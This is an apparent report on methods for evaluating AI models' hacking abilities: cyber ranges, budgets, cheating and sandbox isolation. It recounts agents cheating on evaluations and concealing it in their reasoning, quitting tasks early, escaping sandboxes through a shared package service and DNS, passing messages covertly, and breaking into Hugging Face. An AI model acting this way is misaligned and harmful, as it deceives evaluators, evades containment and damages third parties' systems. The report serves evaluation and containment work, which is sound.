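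Even without active defenders, a range can record what a security team would have noticed and count it against the agent. AISI's ranges impose no such penalty, so an agent can attack indiscriminately without lowering its score. In AgentCyberRange, agents repeatedly triggered honeypots (machines whose only purpose is to attract intruders) and left warnings in the logs. The score counts the machines they took over, so alerts lower it only if a defender intervenes. Reporting both the total steps completed in each run and the steps completed before the first serious alert would be more informative. The second number would be closer to what an attacker could achieve against a company that monitors its logs.

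Ordinary user activity gets the least attention. AISI's list of differences from real networks omits it, and Liu and colleagues describe decoy machines but no simulated staff who log in, send email and open files. Leaving out user activity could bias a result in either direction. Defending an empty network is unrealistically easy because any unexpected connection is suspicious. But the attacker also loses the chance to exploit employees' mistakes, and AgentCyberRange excludes phishing and other forms of deception. Simulated staff will matter more once ranges have active defenders, because without them the defenders won't have to distinguish the attacker from ordinary users.

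The published evidence on industrial equipment comes almost entirely from Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both got stuck in the office-computing part, but the newer Mythos Preview's completions show that a model can get through the simulated industrial part. Cooling Tower is a single range with seven steps, so it can't represent power stations, water works and factories, which use different equipment. AgentCyberRange has no industrial equipment, and its networks contain what an office or software company would have, such as internal wikis and tools for building software.

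The published ranges are also small. The Last Ones has about 20 machines. AgentCyberRange has 156, but they are spread over eight separate networks of 15 to 23 each, so no agent had to work through more than 23. A large company has thousands, which gives an attacker far more to search but also gives the defenders more to keep patched, so a bigger range might be harder or easier. The Fudan agents' trouble with decoys suggests that current models would do worse on a larger range, but nobody has published a direct test of this on these ranges.

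Even a large range would also differ from a real network because its designers have made sure that an attack route exists, and a real network may not have one. AISI ran a small test on a real system by asking several models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. One model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. The tokens for that attack cost less than £150. AISI says that its engineers could follow the route once they saw it but would probably not have found it in a routine review. The test covered only one system, which the testers owned, but it shows that models can chain steps together where nobody has planted weaknesses for them to find.

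### How tests lose their value

A range is informative only while some models succeed and others fail. As of March 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones, but by July one was completing it in 8 of 10 attempts. If a model never failed, AISI would learn only that its abilities exceeded what the range could measure. In April, AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. It planned new ranges with monitoring, detection software on each machine and staff responding to incidents as they happen.

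The same thing, which evaluators call saturation, has happened to smaller tests. AISI uses its short tasks to estimate the longest job, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. It has to cap each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the best models succeed too often for it to calculate an estimate. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. In its safety report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it has dropped CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, because of saturation. Another of its tests, in which models write working exploits for flaws in an older version of Firefox, is nearly saturated too. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

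Saturated tests can still confirm that a model has reached a known level or show how far behind a weaker model is, as The Last Ones did for Kimi K3. But a developer deciding whether its newest model is more dangerous than its predecessor needs a test that the predecessor mostly failed.

A test can also lose value when its solutions become public. Irregular calls this known-solution contamination in *FrontierCyber*, the article introducing its benchmark of that name. Many benchmarks use flaws whose cause, fix or working exploit has already been published. A model may have seen this material in training, so its success may reflect memory as well as reasoning. OpenAI suspected that memory contributed to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Such a score still has some value, since turning a known flaw into a working attack takes skill, but it is weak evidence that the model could have found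 the flaw by itself.

Open ranges are especially likely to end up in training data. Liu and colleagues have published AgentCyberRange's set-up and complete dataset, so anyone can check and repeat their work. Because developers' training data may also include both, a high score by a model from 2027 will be harder to interpret than GPT-5.5's was. AISI's private ranges stay out of training data for longer, but readers have to take the institute's word for how realistic they are.

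### FrontierCyber and the move to real software

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests agents against real phones, routers, databases and other software instead of invented targets, with many of the protections they have in everyday use. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, and Irregular marks these separately because they measure a different ability.

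Every model that attempts a challenge gets the same system, goal, starting position, tools and budget. The goal might be to read a protected file or to keep control of a phone after it restarts. The agent can use any method it finds, and it proves success by recovering a hidden value that only the finished attack would reveal. Irregular also places markers along the way. It might install an app with a unique name on a phone, where a web browser has no legitimate way to see it. If the name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has got further than it should have been able to, even if it never reaches the goal.

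Since nobody knows the solution in advance, nobody knows how hard a challenge is either. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the software and how closely experts have examined it, and it revises the estimate after seeing what models do. The results for Astra show how rough the predictions still are:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
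| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. If the labels were accurate, scores should fall as difficulty rises. Astra's much higher total is still good evidence that it is the stronger model, because both faced the same challenges. Concluding from the table that Astra can handle "hard" targets in general would be risky. Irregular advises judging capability by the whole suite, not by single challenges.

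The main benefit is that success in the test also matters outside it. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device, and the makers can now fix them. However, Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections for that challenge, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary installation. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

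Failure on a real target is harder to interpret than failure on a built range. An agent that makes no progress on The Last Ones has missed a route that certainly exists, but on a real phone there may have been nothing to find within the budget. The test also changes over time, because software makers release fixes and other researchers publish flaws that were secret when the first model was tested. Irregular therefore freezes the suite in dated snapshots and compares models only within the same snapshot and at the same time. A model tested in September may score higher than one tested in June only because solutions were published in between.

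Real targets also carry risks that are mostly absent with invented ones, because a planted flaw exists only on its range. A successful FrontierCyber run can produce a working attack on software that people are using. Until the maker has issued a fix and users have installed it, the record of the run is dangerous, and testers have to protect it as carefully as the model. An agent that escaped such a test might also take with it a method that works elsewhere. Any range that includes real software carries some of this risk. During the AgentCyberRange tests, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, that was not among the intended targets.

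When Irregular finds new flaws, it reports them to the companies concerned and leaves the technical details out of its publications, since some of the affected systems may still be vulnerable. Until the flaws are fixed, outsiders have to take its most important findings on trust.

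## Running the test so that the score can be trusted

Two teams can test the same model on the same range and publish very different scores, because the score depends on how long the agent may work, how many attempts it gets, which tools it has and which successes the testers accept. A developer that bases its safeguards on the score needs to know whether these choices made it too low or too high.

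### When a low score means weak testing

Testers limit how many tokens an agent may use, how long it may run or how many turns it may take (in each turn, the model acts once and sees the result). These limits keep tests affordable, and they did little to lower older models' scores. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from several countries tested two unnamed models on public capture-the-flag challenges. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder set, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate because it kept returning to plans that had already failed. Both models had largely stopped improving before 1 million tokens.

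Models released since November 2025 make much better use of a large budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private tasks with unusually high limits, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Older and newer models both did better, but the newer ones gained more and could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the agents couldn't solve those tasks.

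Each doubling of the token budget raised AISI's success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings. If the pattern continued, achieving the same gain again would require a budget of 1 billion tokens.

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' time horizon (the length of the longest task they can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person) is roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the higher budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months was based on the 2.5-million-token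 limit, so a government using it to plan its defences might expect to have more time than it does.

Small budgets bias the trend because long tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the most like a real intrusion. No model that AISI had tested by then could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, none would have completed it, and the range would not have distinguished a model that could take over the network from one that couldn't.

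Last year's time limit can also be too short for this year's model. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two hours to turn a known flaw into a working attack, then extended the limit to six hours for two of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with around 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. The two-hour results therefore understate the gap between them.

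### Choosing a budget and getting the model to try

Developers can afford large token budgets. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, while Irregular's hardest challenges approached $100. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task. At $10 a run, that comes to about $3,550 per model, which is very little for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model. Full ranges cost more, and so does the staff time needed to check long transcripts.

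Irregular has proposed choosing a budget by "cost per success", the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget the figure is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point on this curve. Choosing that point is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it would be a poor place to stop a safety test, because an attacker who wants to get into one particular bank would pay well above the lowest cost per success.

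McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish scores across a range of budgets. Scores at the top of the range indicate what a well-funded attacker could do, and those at the bottom what someone with little money could do. A score that is still rising at the highest budget, as Mythos Preview's was on The Last Ones, is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more compute still lets models solve harder tasks. More compute doesn't always help. On a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, probably because the model had no good way to check its answers, whereas a hacking agent can usually see whether its exploit worked.

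Even with enough tokens, a model may not make a full effort. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Wang and colleagues read Opus 4.7's transcripts and found that it often stopped early after deciding that the flaw could not be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons, although the researchers had access with the filters off. These failures are weak evidence of either model's hacking skill. Testers should read a sample of failed runs and try other instructions if agents are giving up or refusing.

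Adding instructions to a prompt can lower a model's score. When Seah and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning instructions and a worked example to their basic prompt, both models scored lower on average. One model's success rate on the easier challenges fell from 67.5% to about 62%. Since the best prompt can differ between models, even using the same prompt for all of them can favour one.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested or underperform on purpose. AISI has studied what agents can learn about their test environment and how to detect models that deliberately underperform.

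### When a high score means cheating

Cheating can inflate a score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reports cheating attempts by every model AISI checked and in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI counts a shortcut as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks the task's rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat.

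To find cheating attempts, AISI had another language model read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning and actions, and label suspicious steps. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used human-identified examples of cheating to estimate how much it missed. The monitor still misses some cases, so AISI treats its figures as minimums.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but neighbouring models are too close to rank. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and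 thinks the details of training matter more.

Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target and probing the test software for the answer. Some agents tried several of these in one run. Banning only web searches would therefore still allow many of these attempts.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not reveal the cheating either. Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, wrote none for 87% of its cheating actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Testers therefore need to examine what the model did as well as what it wrote.

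### How much cheating changes a score

AISI's rates count attempts to cheat, many of which fail. Staff manually review the transcripts behind its published capability results, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has contributed to them. If that is right, cheating has mainly meant extra work for AISI. But this assurance depends on reviewers finding what the agents did, which will get harder as models use subtler methods.

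Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's testing centre in late 2025, searched its old transcripts for runs in which agents had succeeded by cheating. They separated two problems. In "solution contamination", the agent finds the answer, for example in an online walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the agent had looked up a solution. On the centre's own version of CVE-Bench, which uses publicly known flaws, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded because the agent crashed the target server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack, and the scoring software accepted this as an exploit.

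These percentages can understate the effect of cheating on a score. If a model appeared to succeed in 20% of all runs, but succeeded by cheating in 4.8% of all runs, almost a quarter of its successes would be false. The effect would also differ between models, because they don't all find the same loophole.

Evaluators have to decide how to score a run in which the agent cheated. Counting it as a failure may understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have found a legitimate solution if the shortcut had not been there. Counting it as a success rewards the shortcut. Discarding it can distort the remaining sample if agents cheat mostly on hard tasks.

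METR tried all three ways of scoring cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software engineering tasks. METR's time horizon uses a 50% success rate, unlike AISI's 80%. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the runs gave 71 hours, according to R&D World, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remained for several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It is better to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, but an outside tester may not have time to do so before a release.

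Some unplanned solutions show real ability. ExploitGym gives the agent a particular flaw to exploit and hides a flag that the agent can normally reach only by running code without permission. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226, including 157 through the intended flaw. In most of the remaining cases that the researchers examined by hand, the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it.

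Wang and colleagues count only exploits of the intended flaw, which makes sense for comparing models on the same problem. A developer worried about misuse should also look at the flag count, because a real attacker can use any flaw that works. Publishing both numbers serves both purposes, provided the testers separate new flaws from looked-up answers.

To check the route, the researchers had two AI judges read the transcript and the exploit. On 58 runs that human experts had also assessed, one judge agreed with the experts every time and the other agreed 56 times. In both disagreements, the second judge wrongly accepted an exploit that used a different flaw from the intended one. It was the only judge for Mythos Preview, so that model's 157 may be slightly too high.

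### Tasks that can't be solved

A failure is informative only if an agent can solve the task by the intended route. If that route doesn't exist, a perfect hacker and a useless one both score zero when they follow it, and only agents that find another way can score higher. A few such tasks can therefore lower the scores of honest agents and give dishonest ones an advantage.

AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, which made it impossible to solve. The agent kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

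OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had a larger set of suspect tasks. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

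This is strong evidence that the unauthorised discussion was concentrated among agents working on tasks that no model could finish. It doesn't prove that the 198 tasks were impossible, since some may only have been too hard for the models OpenAI had tried. It also doesn't prove that impossibility caused the behaviour. An agent that solves its task has little reason to ask for help, so unsolved tasks would dominate the discussion even if they all had solutions. Stuck agents also tend to run for longer, which gives them more time to find the board. OpenAI found that participation could rise with both task difficulty and the number of reasoning tokens an agent used, so the raw percentages aren't enough to separate these explanations.

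Other evidence makes it likely that impossible tasks contribute to cheating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. They concluded that agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, one where the target could not be exploited through the specified flaw. Still, an impossible task is not enough to make an agent join in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. An experiment could measure the effect more directly by randomly assigning agents with the same budget either a solvable task or a broken copy of it.

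Wijk and colleagues also report an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that about 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve by the intended route. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, far more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. One likely reason is that OpenAI's scoring software checked only for the correct flag, so it would have counted one of these tasks as solved if a model reached the flag through a different flaw. Past successes are therefore weak evidence that a task can be solved as intended, unless someone has also checked how the agent succeeded.

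The most direct check is to have a person or script complete the intended solution in the exact environment the agent will use. Testers should repeat this check after any change to the software or network rules, because a task that worked with internet access may fail without it. When Seah and colleagues scanned transcripts from the easier of their two sets of challenges, they found failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks but very few of the easy ones. Some of the hard tasks' apparent difficulty may therefore have come from the set-up.

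Testers may have no reference solution to run for exploits at the edge of human ability. ExploitGym does not have a reference exploit for every task because they are so hard to write, and Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real products, has the same problem. Testers can keep such tasks, but they should report them separately from tasks with a confirmed solution and give the agent an acceptable way to stop. One model in the international exercise regularly used a "give up" tool long before it ran out of tokens. OpenAI is expanding its use of automated graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

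Giving an agent an easy way to quit a task can also lower its score, as Opus 4.7's early exits on ExploitGym suggest. Testers can measure this by offering the same option on tasks they know are solvable and counting how often the agent takes it.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent takes no unsanctioned action in *n* runs. Its true rate of such actions could still be above zero. If the chance of one in any run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

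*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The same calculation applies when an agent never succeeds at an attack.

| Independent runs with no event | Upper limit from 3/*n* | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 122 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones. By this calculation, it could still have had a 26% chance of success per attempt. An attacker would then need about four attempts on average, so the ten failures don't rule out a successful attack costing around $330, based on AISI's estimate of $85 per attempt.

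The July evaluation in which AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions had 122 runs. Even if every run had been clean, the true rate could have been as high as 2.4%, or about 240 incidents in every 10,000 runs. An even split among the seven models would have given each about 17 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, a model with 17 clean runs could still have had a true rate of up to about 18%.

The formula also assumes that the testers notice every event. If their monitor had an independent 80% chance of catching each unsanctioned action, the limit would rise to about 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.1% for 122 runs.

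More seriously, the runs have to be independent. In the July incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When one agent found a useful trick, hundreds of others could copy it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The results no longer measured each agent's ability separately, so counting them as 1,200 independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence. In the extreme case where 122 runs fall into ten groups and every agent in a group does the same thing, there are only ten independent observations, and the upper limit goes back to 26%.

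Runs of the same task can be linked even if they don't communicate, because a fault in the task affects all of them. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. After that, money may be better spent on different tasks. A single attempt is too few, however, since one model in their study succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of 79 tasks.

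Testers should also report the average success rate per attempt separately from the share of tasks solved at least once, which is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>).

### What to disclose with a score

AISI wrote in March that some organisations report the limits they set on tokens, turns, cost and time, but that the practice was not yet consistent. Those limits are only part of what a reader needs. A report on a cyber evaluation should give at least the following:

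- **Model version.** The report should identify the exact version tested and say whether the developer changed it before release.
- **Safeguards removed.** The report should name each filter that was off and say whether the model kept its trained refusals, as the models tested on ExploitGym did. With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 was blocked before its first action in 88.2% of cases and made no progress towards an exploit in the others.
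- **Budget.** This includes tokens, turns, running time and cost, along with how many runs hit a limit and whether the score was still rising.
- **Attempts.** Readers need the number of runs per task and the rule for combining them. They also need to know what feedback the agent received. In AISI's capture-the-flag tests, the software told agents whether they had completed the task, so they could try again after a wrong answer.
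- **Tools.** The report should list the software and internet access available to the agent. When Seah and colleagues removed a tool for running Python programs, both models found ways around the loss, but one used 13 times as many tokens on the easier challenges and the other 120 times as many.
- **Human help.** Hints, restarts and instructions written for one model all count. So does a person choosing which of the agent's ideas it should pursue.
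- **Excluded runs.** Testers should state how many runs they dropped or repeated and why, how they scored cheating and refusals, and what the result would have been with those runs included.

ExploitGym's result for Mythos Preview shows how much these details matter. ExploitGym reports that the model succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, with one attempt per task and a two-hour limit. Those limits probably make the score too low. The paper also discloses that the model had an extra file of instructions and that the targets' standard defences were off. When the researchers turned those defences on and reran the successful tasks, the number of working exploits fell to 45.

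## Isolating the range from real systems

An agent that can take over a simulated network can use the same skills on the computers that run the simulation. Testers therefore put several layers of isolation between the agent and real systems, so that a single failure doesn't let it escape. OpenAI had several such layers in July 2026, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face, largely because many separate runs could use the same service for installing software.

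### What each layer should stop

The innermost layer is usually a container, which limits the files and programs the agent's code can see. If a task involves only one folder, the container can expose only that folder. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. An agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel can escape its container and take over the rest of the machine.

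A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the same flaw gives the agent control of only the virtual machine. To get further, the agent has to break the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from the physical server. The Stack reports that OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj recommended small virtual machines over containers for running agents' code in a conference talk, warning that a model might try to take control of its host in an overzealous attempt to help. Testers can also combine the two. APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's current design, describes a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine.

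The host is the machine that everything else runs on. Testers should assume that an agent will sometimes reach it, and should keep little of value there. If the host stores passwords for other systems, an agent that reaches it can quickly get into those systems too.

The network boundary should stop an escaped agent from reaching the internet or the developer's other systems. A firewall controls which addresses the sandbox can contact. It has to run outside the sandbox, because an agent with full control of a machine can change any firewall rule on that machine.

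Even a well-isolated agent usually needs something from outside, such as software packages or a place to send logs. Testers tend to provide these through central services that many runs share. Each service is an opening in the network boundary, so it should do one job and refuse all other requests. If the service can reach the internet, it may also give the agent a way to send traffic outside.

Runs also need to be isolated from one another. Otherwise, agents can share answers, which makes the scores unreliable, or share stolen passwords and attack methods. Blocking network traffic between runs is not enough if they can write to the same storage. Sharing a physical server may also be a problem. In OpenAI's later tests, agents in separate virtual machines on one server exchanged messages without a network or a shared writable file, although most of the tests gave them hints.

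*Guillotine* (2025) proposes closing leaks of this kind by designing the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, storage and network hardware. It also recommends physical fail-safes in case every other layer fails. The operator could use a mechanism to disconnect the network cables or, in an extreme case, flood the data centre.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's sandboxes for cyber evaluations had no direct internet access, but agents often had to install software. OpenAI therefore hosted its own instance of Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches packages from public sources and keeps copies. This is sensible in principle, because the agents never have to contact a public source themselves. In its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test set-up a "highly isolated environment" in which agents could use the network only to install packages.

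Agents had found other uses for Artifactory well before July. On 12 May, an agent in a training run lacked a file that its task required, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More notes followed, and the service became a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given many runs the same login, which was meant for installing packages but also allowed them to leave files. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw to reach the internet through Artifactory.

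On 26 June, agents in a cyber evaluation gained administrator control of Artifactory, and by 4 July they were using it so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took the service offline the next day and had a rebuilt version running on 6 July. It removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make, then resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service, and later that day they had a new message board.

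On 9 July, two agents independently took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The second then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent instead got out through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI had deliberately allowed through the firewall.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have solutions to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On 11 July, agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face production server. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. The intrusion continued until 13 July.

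Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, a day after an alert about its own systems, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

Two models took part in the intrusion. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of it. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and only a few employees used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards, had a smaller role. One of its agents repeated an attack on another Hugging Face server, but Hugging Face's access controls blocked the agent's attempts to go further. Other GPT-5.6 Sol agents read or copied small amounts of private data.

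OpenAI's report gives these effects:

| Whose systems | What agents did | Limits of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, copied production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories | A code change that agents proposed never reached production |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Took over the customer's container and used it as a relay | Modal's own platform remained secure |
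| An unnamed hosting service | Used one customer's account to store files and credentials | OpenAI found no effect beyond that account |
| OpenAI's research infrastructure | Gained administrator control of Artifactory and a research cluster, and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys | OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products |

Some of the private data from Hugging Face ended up in public datasets, where anyone could have downloaded it. OpenAI also reported, in an update to its first disclosure, that agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents used one account as a relay, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two.

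The worst damage to OpenAI's own infrastructure came on 19 July, after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. One group of agents broke out of the container that ran Artifactory, took control of the host machine and moved into connected systems. Another group ran on a third model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different later training. This group regained administrator access using keys it found in Artifactory, which agents from a separate run of a different model, six days earlier, had stolen and left there.

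### One trusted service between separate environments

Every sandbox could contact Artifactory, and Artifactory could contact the internet, even though each sandbox would have looked separate from the others and from the internet on a diagram. An agent that can make a service send requests can in effect reach anything the service can reach. Testers therefore have to follow every chain of connections to its end, not just check what the sandbox can contact directly.

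The same service also broke the separation between runs. Any two of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board could exchange information without a network connection to each other.

This explains why the repair on 6 July lasted less than two days. OpenAI fixed one flaw and removed the login that agents had misused, but every sandbox could still contact the same service, and the service could still contact the internet. An agent only had to find another flaw, and Artifactory is a large program with many features that a sandbox doesn't need. According to OpenAI, the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect, because the leaders handling the outage had not grasped the board's significance.

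A better fix would have been to remove the connection. OpenAI could have loaded approved packages in advance onto a server with no internet access and given each run its own read-only copy. Agents might still have broken into such a server, but they would have found no route out and no place to leave messages. On 20 July, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment.

The Stack criticised OpenAI's engineers for strengthening the sandbox while nobody paid enough attention to Artifactory, the vulnerable connection across its perimeter. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the flaws in Artifactory were previously unknown. That is a reasonable defence of the original design, but a much weaker one of the decision to resume testing on 7 July, because staff knew by then that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory.

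The design may also reflect an older idea of the threat. By June 2024, OpenAI was already blocking outbound traffic by default and running riskier tasks in more strongly isolated containers, according to its description of its research infrastructure. Much of that description concerns protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft, which is a different problem from containing an agent.

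The open connection may have affected the models as well as the test. The research model had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data between agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the model. It believes training reinforced this behaviour and probably made Artifactory a more obvious choice for a message board. If so, isolating only the final evaluation would be too late, because a model can learn to look for openings during training.

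### The offline redesign

OpenAI first responded by blocking all outbound traffic from the affected research environment and requiring a small virtual machine for every run. By 18 August, it had adopted a broader standard, writing that a single compromise of a run or a supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. The company was also removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing permanent access rights.

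The technical report, published later that month, adds that high-risk runs must not have internet access, either directly or through another system. Two separate sets of network controls enforce this, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Further controls should prevent a compromised machine from changing its own network boundary. The need for these further controls became clear on 19 July, when agents with stolen credentials created new public entry points in OpenAI's cloud network, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

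A second layer of isolation helps only if it can fail separately from the first. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting past each layer and the layers are independent, it has a 0.25% chance of getting past both (0.05<sup>2</sup>). If one stolen administrator password disables both, its chance of getting past both is at least its chance of stealing that password, however strong each layer looks by itself.

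The new arrangements failed on 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI published the standard. According to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*, a model in training got around the internet restrictions through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, and communicated with an outside chatbot. The cause was a gap in OpenAI's DNS configuration. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed.

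Contacting a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into a company, but the lapse still showed a weakness in the design. Like Artifactory, DNS is a service that many systems depend on and that normally passes requests to outside servers. OpenAI had removed one shared service with an outside connection but left a usable route through another. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) concluded that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient.

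OpenAI paused work that gave its most capable models access to tools. It stopped training for 11 days and restarted on 1 October. It published the new design on 23 October, in a post that also describes how it used its strongest models to attack the boundary.

The main change is that OpenAI's models in training no longer use the live internet. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) presents this as a response to the series of incidents. The models instead search and browse a large number of real web pages that OpenAI has saved and indexed. They can still use a browser, run code and operate a computer, but each task has its own permitted tools, files and services. Only agents that are supposed to work together can share certain resources.

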